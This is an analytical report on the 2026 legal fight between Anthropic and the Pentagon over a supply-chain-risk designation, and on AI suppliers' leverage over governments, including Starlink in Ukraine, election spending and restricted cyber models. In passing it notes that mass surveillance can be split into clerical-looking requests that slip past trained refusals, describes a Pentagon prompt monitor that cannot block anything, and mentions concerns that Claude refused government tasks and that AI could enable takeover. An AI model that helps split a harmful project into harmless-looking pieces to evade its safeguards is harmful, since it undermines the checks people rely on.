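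When the government reacts to a contractor's speech as a customer, for instance by ending a contract, courts apply a more lenient test. Lin held that this test didn't apply, because a customer can't forbid other companies from dealing with a supplier. She thought the government would fail the lenient test too. At the hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer declined to say yes or no.

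She also found that the government had denied Anthropic the fair procedure, or due process, that the Fifth Amendment requires. When the government damages someone's reputation, it normally owes them a hearing only if they also lose something they had a legal right to, a combination that lawyers call "stigma-plus". In 1971, the Supreme Court held that due process protection applied to a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. Anthropic had likewise lost its reputation and its right to compete for government work, so Lin thought the government should have given it notice and a chance to reply first. She saw no emergency, since the Pentagon decides when to install any new Claude model. Notice might also have made a difference, because Michael's memorandum relied on a mistake about Anthropic's access to its models that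 the company could have corrected.

Lin read the statute's words "adversary" and "subvert" as describing covert attacks, not contract terms that a supplier openly insists on. "An IT vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly, she wrote. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and finished it on the first working day after Hegseth had announced the result. Hegseth then sent six identical notices to congressional committees, none of which discussed the less intrusive measures that the law required him to consider.

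Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute authorised it and argued that Hegseth couldn't have meant it literally. But he had never withdrawn it, and Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to firms that disobeyed.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, holding that the company hadn't proved the president lacked the power to order every agency to stop using Claude. A future president might therefore be able to give such an order for a better reason and with a fairer procedure.

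Her retaliation ruling also depends on Anthropic having spoken publicly. A company that turned down the Pentagon privately and never criticised it would have to rely mainly on the statute and due process, because refusing to sign a contract isn't obviously speech. Companies that expect retaliation may therefore be safer explaining their refusal in public, even though Michael treated publicity as part of the threat.

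### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The judges in Washington were wary of interfering from the start. In April they refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

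Anthropic argued that Congress was concerned with something more sinister than a disagreement over terms. In its opening brief, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026), the company said Hegseth had found no "malicious code, hidden access, or covert ties to a foreign adversary".

Katsas and Rao didn't think he needed to. They read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's rehearing petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how Claude works. Katsas therefore called the manipulation a "certainty", not merely a risk, RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but the definition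 turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted by ETV Bharat.

A practical argument for ignoring motive is that if an air-defence system doesn't fire, the soldiers relying on it are in the same danger whatever the supplier intended. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Judge Lin had given little weight to either. The refusals she discussed came from the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had taken no step to stop the operation.

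The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure would work. According to the National Law Review, it held that he could choose a "clean break" over the expense and delay of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Anthropic objected that the designation had branded it a threat, which ending a contract would not have done. The judges answered that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging. Their answer is only partly convincing, because the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience without calling the supplier dangerous, and doing so wouldn't bind other contractors.

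They were also sceptical about the harm, given how much Anthropic's reported value had grown. Judge Lin gave little weight to similar evidence because her injunction had lifted most of the measures in March. Her point is sound for the measures she suspended, but the § 4713 exclusion stayed in force, so the company's growth suggests it could survive losing the Pentagon's business.

The constitutional claims failed too. On the free speech claim, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. It noted that the department had tolerated years of advocacy on AI safety and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. On the due process claim, it held that a chance to object afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly. Anthropic got that chance, but it had to persuade the department that had just excluded it.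 The Pentagon confirmed its decision in June, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, thought the majority had misread the statute. She relied on a common rule for interpreting lists, under which the named examples limit the general term that follows them. If a park sign bans "cars, lorries, motorcycles and other vehicles", most people would conclude that a pushchair is allowed. In § 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so Henderson took it to cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation, according to the National Law Review. She would not have treated Anthropic's restrictions as a supply-chain risk, because the company had built them openly.

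She also wrote that under the ruling, the next contractor to insist on a term the government doesn't want could "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted by MeriTalk. She said this would be true even if the term were lawful and the contractor applied it in good faith. She didn't believe Congress intended this when it passed a law against threats such as foreign sabotage.

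The majority's best answer is that Congress chose different words in 2018, writing "any person" where the older law had "an adversary" and "manipulate" where it had "subvert". Courts usually assume that such changes are meant to change the law's meaning. But Henderson's reading still leaves the newer law broader, since it would cover a dishonest American supplier who is not an adversary. His reading also gives "maliciously" a purpose, which the word would hardly have if any deliberate control over a product counted.

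### Where the two courts disagree

The rulings interpret two different statutes, and those interpretations are compatible. The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California result, because § 3252 requires an adversary and § 4713 doesn't. The rulings are also compatible in practice, since the Pentagon may keep Claude out of defence work but, under Lin's judgment, may not stop its contractors from using Claude for other purposes.

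The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on 3 March, after the same negotiation. Lin concluded that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for his actions, while Katsas and Rao concluded that it wasn't the cause. Part of the difference may be that Lin also had to account for the February orders, which went far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases and were full of abusive language. But she held that the § 3252 designation was also retaliation, and it had much the same effect as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

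Most plausibly, each court was partly right. Anthropic's views hadn't changed much by autumn 2025, but the Pentagon's demands had, so the company would probably have lost its contract for the refusal alone. But the refusal doesn't explain why the government also acted against Anthropic's work for the Treasury or its sales to companies that happen to supply the army. Anger at being criticised in public explains that much better.

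The courts also disagree about hearings. Lin relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that the government should have let Hesai respond before listing it, and couldn't presume that a response would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in the Anthropic case excused the Pentagon's procedural failings because a prior hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to the petition quoted by The Vanguard USA. By that reasoning, an official owes a company less of a hearing if he has already made up his mind. An urgent threat can justify acting before a hearing, but the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude.

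### What else could count as manipulation

Lawyers for government contractors worry that the majority's definition covers almost any modern software. The National Law Review gives the examples of a supplier that cuts off customers for non-payment and a developer who can send out updates. An update changes how a program works, so the developer could "manipulate" it. Other AI developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could probably make a similar case against them.

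The government opposed a rehearing, telling the court that the dispute raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The statute gives this some support, because meeting the definition isn't enough. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. An ordinary update from a cooperative supplier would seldom justify either finding. But these requirements limit the secretary only if courts are willing to check the findings, and the majority largely deferred to Hegseth on both. The companies most exposed are therefore probably those in a dispute with the Pentagon, rather than those with unusual software.

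Trade groups told Judge Lin that the measures had already affected companies other than Anthropic, with "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and members unsure what the rules required when Claude had helped to make part of a product. The claim about confusion is easy to believe, because Hegseth had announced a ban that his own lawyers wouldn't defend. Still, the trade groups have an interest in the outcome, since contractors want as much freedom from the Pentagon as they can get. In another brief, 38 people who work on AI said the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

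According to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, AFPI was the only outside group supporting the government in Washington. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former service secretaries, the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute also supported it. Rozenshtein, Ball and Patel signed briefs for Anthropic too, so their published arguments come from people who took its side in court. The briefs did not persuade two of the three judges, and their number is better evidence of who felt threatened than of what "manipulate" means.

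### The appeals

Anthropic has asked either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into "one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth skipped the statute's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. In *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Varona (2026) reports the company's warning that American firms could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the ruling stands. The court had not announced a decision on the petition by early December.

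In the California case, the government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The day after Lin's final ruling in August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling too. By early December, no news report had confirmed an appeal.

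## Whether a supplier's restrictions can constrain a government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, and the appeals judges in Washington accepted that the company might obstruct the military. Whether a supplier can do so depends partly on technical control, meaning whether it can see or stop what the customer does with the model. It also depends on leverage, the ability to win terms because the other side would lose more if the relationship ended. A supplier can have one without the other. In February 2026 Anthropic had almost no technical control over the copies of Claude that the Pentagon was running, but a good deal of leverage, because the Pentagon had no other frontier model on its classified networks.

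### What Anthropic could do to Claude on Pentagon systems

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (August 2026), Judge Lin of the Northern District of California found that a copy of Claude was static once the Pentagon was running it. Anthropic couldn't alter it, shut it down or read what officials typed into it, she found. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

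That left only the customer's promise to follow the usage policy. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. It could then have complained, gone to court or refused to supply the next model, but the copy the customer already had would have kept running.

In February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quoted two people familiar with the talks who disagreed about how much Anthropic could see. One doubted that the company had enough visibility to be comfortable with every use, while the other said it did have visibility and was confident that users followed its policies. Lin's finding is better evidence because, although it relies on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, the government had strong reason to rebut him and didn't. Anthropic could still hear about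 some uses from partners such as Palantir, which may be what the more confident source meant.

The government's argument changed as this became clear. On 17 March Emil Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only new versions of the model. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

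### Refusals trained into the next model

The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic would build something unwelcome into a later version of Claude. A restriction that Anthropic trains into Claude works even on a network the company can't reach. The D.C. Circuit's opinion gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom.

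The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the government had by then dropped its claim about tampering after deployment. The majority relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. But an update to Claude is a whole new model, which the Pentagon can reject.

At the hearing in May, Axios reported, Judge Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or at the one everyone knew the Pentagon would need in three months, because AI would be "totally different" by then. This seems right. Anthropic couldn't interfere with an operation already under way. Its real technical power was over which models the Pentagon could have next, since a customer who turns down every new version will soon have an old model.

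Trained refusals are also a clumsy way to enforce a ban on mass surveillance. Someone compiling files on thousands of people could ask a model to summarise one bank record at a time, and each request would look like clerical work. A model that refused all such requests would be of little use for the foreign intelligence work that Anthropic allowed. A contract can forbid the whole project, but the supplier then has to trust the customer to comply.

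### Starlink in Ukraine

A supplier that runs the service itself has much more control. It can record requests, block some of them, change the model overnight and close the account. The best-known wartime example involves satellites rather than AI. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, and Elon Musk's SpaceX could switch coverage on or off by area.

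In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided through Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection and the attack failed. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account to say that the policy of not providing coverage there was older than the attack, that the Ukrainians hadn't known about it, and that Musk had only reaffirmed it that night.

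Reuters published a more serious allegation in July 2025. Citing three people familiar with the order, it reported that Musk had cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Musk says he declined to extend a service in Crimea, while Reuters described him withdrawing one during a battle. The difference would matter much more to a lawyer reading the contract than to a commander, because in both versions an executive decided where an army could communicate, and the troops apparently learned of it when the signal failed. Patel's imaginary Starlink contract, with its clause about unauthorised wars, is therefore not so far-fetched.

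A buyer can sometimes buy control over a live service. SpaceX later launched Starshield, a military version of Starlink, and Isaacson wrote that it let the American government decide how to use the system. Claude Gov already gave the Pentagon similar control, since the model ran where Anthropic had no access to it.

OpenAI's Pentagon deal reportedly included a technical "safety layer". In an internal memo that the press later published, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed it as "safety theater". His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI is a rival. But a safety layer limits a government only if the government can't remove it, and that depends on who runs the layer.

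### How much restriction a state will put up with

A customer that wants to keep buying may obey terms that the supplier can't enforce. How much it will accept depends on its alternatives.

Suppose the best model would be worth 100 to a state without its supplier's restrictions, and the next best, which has no restrictions, is worth 92. Both have the same price, and switching would cost 5 in testing, retraining and rebuilt software. Switching would leave the state with 92 − 5 = 87, so it will stay as long as the restrictions reduce the best model's value by no more than 100 − 87 = 13. That limit is the quality gap (8) plus the switching cost (5).

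| | Close rival, easy switch | Distant rival, hard switch |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best model | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the next best | 92 | 40 |
| Cost of switching | 5 | 30 |
| What the state has if it leaves | 87 | 10 |
| Most that restrictions can cost before it leaves | 13 | 90 |

When the rival's model is far worse and switching is hard, the state will accept restrictions that remove up to nine-tenths of its current model's value before it changes supplier. A supplier in that position could almost dictate terms.

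If the close rival also has restrictions that lower its value to the state by 10, switching to it is worth only 77. The original supplier can then impose restrictions that lower its own value by up to 23. Companies that refuse together therefore have much more leverage than one that refuses alone, so the Pentagon had good reason to care what terms Anthropic's competitors would accept.

The supplier's leverage also doesn't last once the state has left. By then the state has paid 5 to switch and has a model worth 92. Switching back would cost another 5, so the original supplier could win the state back only with restrictions that reduce the value of its model to the state by less than 3.

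### What a threat of punishment changes

Suppose the contract is worth 10 to the company, and dropping its restrictions would mean a loss of 15 from departing staff, a damaged reputation and a bad conscience. The company refuses to drop them, because losing 10 is better than losing 15. If the government then threatens a punishment that would lose the company another 50, refusing would mean losing 60, so the company gives in, although the government's alternatives are no better than before.

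The threat works only if the company believes it. If the company thinks a court will probably block the punishment, it will multiply the 50 by the chance of being punished. In this example, it will hold out if it thinks that chance is below one in ten. So a reliable court strengthens a company's bargaining position even before anyone sues.

The gap was wider in Anthropic's case. It stood to lose an agreement worth at most $200 million, and it estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions in 2026, including at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. If that estimate was even roughly right, the measures would cost Anthropic at least ten times what the contract was worth. Anthropic refused anyway, so either it cared very much about its two restrictions or it expected to win in court.

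A government can do this kind of damage without a formal designation. Dwarkesh Patel points out that the US government controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law and has contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic's chips and funding. It could make dropping Anthropic an unspoken condition of those contracts. But he expects that if AI becomes part of everything technology companies make, most companies told to choose would give up a Pentagon contract worth a tiny fraction of their revenue rather than their AI supplier.

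Punishing a supplier also hurts the government. If the restrictions in the first example reduce the model's value to the state by only 3, the state has a model worth 97, and driving the supplier away leaves it with 87. It might still do so to frighten other suppliers. In February, one of Axios' sources acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for the Pentagon's talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

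### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

At the time, those three companies' models were available only on the military's unclassified systems, where the companies had already lifted their ordinary safeguards. A source told Axios that only xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" at every level of classification. OpenAI's position was less clear. On 27 February it said it shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), and within hours of the break it announced its own Pentagon deal. Google signed a deal in April. The Pentagon could then get frontier models for classified work without accepting Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's remaining leverage was any advantage in the quality of its models and the difficulty of switching to another supplier.

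A senior official had conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. The 180-day removal order affected systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with "no viable alternative".

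Some of the people who had to carry out the order thought it was a mistake. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that some were delaying in the hope of a settlement, and that staff were using Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude had previously done. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows that its builders had made with Anthropic's coding tool. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said replacing a system and certifying the new one could take 12 to 18 months.

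According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that the Defense Department told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the same article cites several people familiar with the matter who said that the military had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven.

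These accounts are hard to reconcile. Palantir may have moved Maven's main functions off Claude but left it in some minor parts of the system, or the BBC's sources may have been out of date. Even if the department's announcement was accurate, the removal finished a little over seven months after Hegseth's order, about five weeks late. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

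It is harder to tell whether the replacements were as good. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he could hardly have said otherwise. In March an IT contractor had told Military Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, but the official was mostly complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.

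For classified work, the Pentagon was probably closer to the hard case in the table in February, and closer to the easy one by autumn. Anthropic's leverage lasted for months, which wasn't long enough to change the Pentagon's terms. For much of that time, the Pentagon fought in Iran with a model it had called an unacceptable risk, presumably still under both restrictions. This suggests that the restrictions hindered it little in that war, though a later war might have been different.

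### How far behind the open models are

No supplier can withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download. One such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index that Hot Air cited. But the Pentagon is unlikely to put a Chinese model on its classified networks, so it might have to accept a weaker open model.

How much a lag matters depends on the task. Patel expects that the best models of early 2027 may be capable of mass surveillance if someone removes their safeguards, and that open models will be able to do the same by late 2027 or 2028. A government that wants software to describe what a camera sees doesn't need the best model. The next best will soon do that job nearly as well, so a company's refusal would delay the surveillance by a year or so. Finding flaws in an enemy's network is different because the defenders may be using the newest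 models to fix them, so a supplier with a lead of even a few months could have real leverage.

So the restriction that Amodei defended mainly on principle is also the one a government can most easily get around by using another model.

### What purchasing safeguards cost

Michael put some of the blame on the Pentagon. He told reporters that relying on a single model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any company's model might fall behind. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that military buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate what the remedies would cost, but it is possible to say roughly who would pay for each and how.

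The obvious remedy is to have several suppliers. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software that sends tasks to the models and converts the answers into a common format, so that it can replace a model without rebuilding everything around it. The state would have to maintain this software, certify every model and train people on more than one. It would also give up some performance, because software that works with any model can't make full use of the best model's particular strengths.

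If all this cut the cost of switching from 30 to 5 in the hard case in the table, the state's limit would fall from 90 to 65. The other 60 is the difference in quality, which a second supplier can't remove unless its model is better. Having several suppliers also doesn't help much if they all insist on the same restriction.

A government can also hold its own copy of the weights, which protects it against a cutoff like the one Reuters described in Ukraine. The Pentagon had most of this protection in practice with Claude Gov, but no clear right to keep using the model after a contract ended. The supplier would charge for that right and for the extra risk of theft. The government would also need its own chips and engineers, or a cloud company willing to provide them. A neutral third party could hold the weights and release them only if the supplier withdrew, but the army might then have to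 wait while the two sides argued over what counts as withdrawal.

A right to keep an old version matters most when the supplier hosts the model, because the supplier could otherwise replace it without asking. The customer avoids new refusals and other unwelcome changes, but misses improvements and keeps the old model's faults, including any weaknesses that attackers have learned to exploit. The supplier has to keep running the old model on chips it would rather use for the new one. As Katsas's remark implies, this right stays valuable for months rather than years.

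Notice before withdrawal is easy to write into a contract, but the notice period has to be longer than the time the buyer needs to switch suppliers. The Pentagon needed about seven months in 2026, so 90 days would have been too short, and Saunders' estimate suggests that some systems might need more than a year. Most of the burden falls on the supplier, which has to keep serving a customer whose conduct it may think is wrong. A company with serious objections would probably want an exception for its red lines, which could leave the buyer with little protection. If Musk's account is right, notice also wouldn't have helped the Ukrainians at Sevastopol, because he was refusing to extend the service rather than withdrawing it. To prevent such a refusal, a buyer needs a contract that lists the places and uses the supplier must support.

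Independent testing can show which tasks a model refuses before anyone depends on it. The Pentagon's existing tests of Claude use prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those of people and earlier models. This should catch common refusals, but rare ones are much harder to find. One of Axios' sources worried about a one-in-a-million chance that a model would do something unpredictable. A million realistic tests would have only a 63 percent chance of revealing a fault that rare, and reaching 95 percent would take about three million. Testers would have to start again with every new model, and soldiers would have to use the old one until the tests were finished.

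Each of these demands also makes the government a less attractive customer. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) used surveys and interviews to ask decision-makers at AI companies about selling to the Pentagon. They found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract rules, and they preferred flexible, negotiated agreements to fixed requirements. A buyer that insisted on copies of the weights, old versions and a year's notice might therefore lose some of the competing suppliers it relies on. The Pentagon could probably get many of these terms from companies that are close rivals, since several of them accepted "all lawful uses" in 2026. It would have a harder time with a company that was far ahead of the others.

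## Whether AI companies are gaining power over the state

A government with several suppliers and its own copies of the model weights can ignore most of what any one company wants in a contract. But AI companies can pay for election campaigns, become so important to the economy that officials are afraid to hurt them, or decide who gets a dangerous capability first. Some researchers think AI could eventually let a small group take over a country without soldiers to obey it. By 2026 companies were spending heavily on elections and choosing who could use their most dangerous models, but a takeover was still a forecast.

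### What the election money bought

Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them spent at least $117 million, mostly from the technology industry, on the 2026 midterms, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and favours light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen. Public First spent more than $63 million and favours stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated non-profit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

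Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 of them won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over a June primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. But OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. Leading the Future then spent over $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost a race her party normally wins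 easily. It also spent $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

Leading the Future copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which punishes a few opponents to make other politicians cautious. This probably works best on subjects voters don't care about. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money. Even the largest sums often failed. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and other businesses, spent more than $445 million, including $205 million on a losing Senate campaign in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

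The money may still help block laws. Most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an industry can often stop one with the support of a determined minority of senators. Public First therefore needs far more support in Congress than Leading the Future does.

### Calls to the president

A few phone calls may have achieved more than either network. On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, and the White House had invited executives to watch. Görgen (2026) recounts in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk and David Sacks each spoke to Trump between the previous evening and that morning. Trump then postponed the signing, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

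The draft was voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, but it would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before their launch. The order Trump signed in June asked for up to 30 days. The calls may not have caused the change, since Trump could have reached the same view himself. If they did, the callers won a large concession with very little effort.

The calls didn't protect the industry for long. Soon after Trump signed the weaker order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The callers' influence also depended on Trump's willingness to listen, and Zuckerberg and Musk could probably have reached him even if they had made their fortunes in oil.

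### An industry too important to stop

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. One of his worries is that as the economy, the army and people's private lives come to rely on AI, stopping its development will become too painful. Investors are also building data centres on the assumption that progress will continue.

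The American economy already depends on this investment to some degree. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that spending on computing equipment and software was about 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow, perhaps offsetting half the loss. By late 2025, seven large technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

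More people may soon have a financial stake in AI companies. In September OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing public share offerings that could set records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If pension funds bought the shares, a president who blocked a model might also reduce voters' savings. Politicians are already arguing about what would happen if the boom ended. On 29 October House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies, although HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) notes that nobody had formally proposed a bailout.

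This kind of dependence protects the industry better than any one company. When Anthropic's models became unavailable in June, most customers could use OpenAI's, so the government could hurt Anthropic without doing much damage to the economy. Halting every leading company at once would do far more damage. Barnett thinks society's dependence on AI is hard to reverse but companies' political influence is reversible, and he expects each to make the other worse.

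### Choosing who gets Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. It didn't put the model on sale. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their own systems. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

Caution was sensible, but it gave Anthropic the unusual power to choose who could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. A software maker that Anthropic left out had to wait, and so did its customers.

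This power matters less the sooner others catch up. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting security flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In October, Epoch estimated that models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. A company can therefore decide for perhaps half a year who gets a given ability, and can do so again only if its next model is also ahead.

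SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) reported that in June the US government was approving access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had personally pressed Sam Altman to get other agencies' agreement first. In July the White House was considering taking a decisive role in choosing who could join programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak, according to a CNBC story retold in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. A White House official denied that the government approved or rejected releases and said all cooperation was voluntary.

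DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by late August the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, wanted access to "all" AI models. So the companies had this choice largely to themselves for only a few months.

### The weaknesses in encryption

In July Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use, and the company published both.

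The companies kept their later findings secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they might with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. According to a New York Times report, summarised by Digg in early December, the NSA also wanted to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

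On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

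The evidence doesn't establish that two companies defied the NSA. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all the companies paused, and a company could pause without announcing it. The White House also promoted the joint statement, which it is unlikely to have done if it had felt defied.

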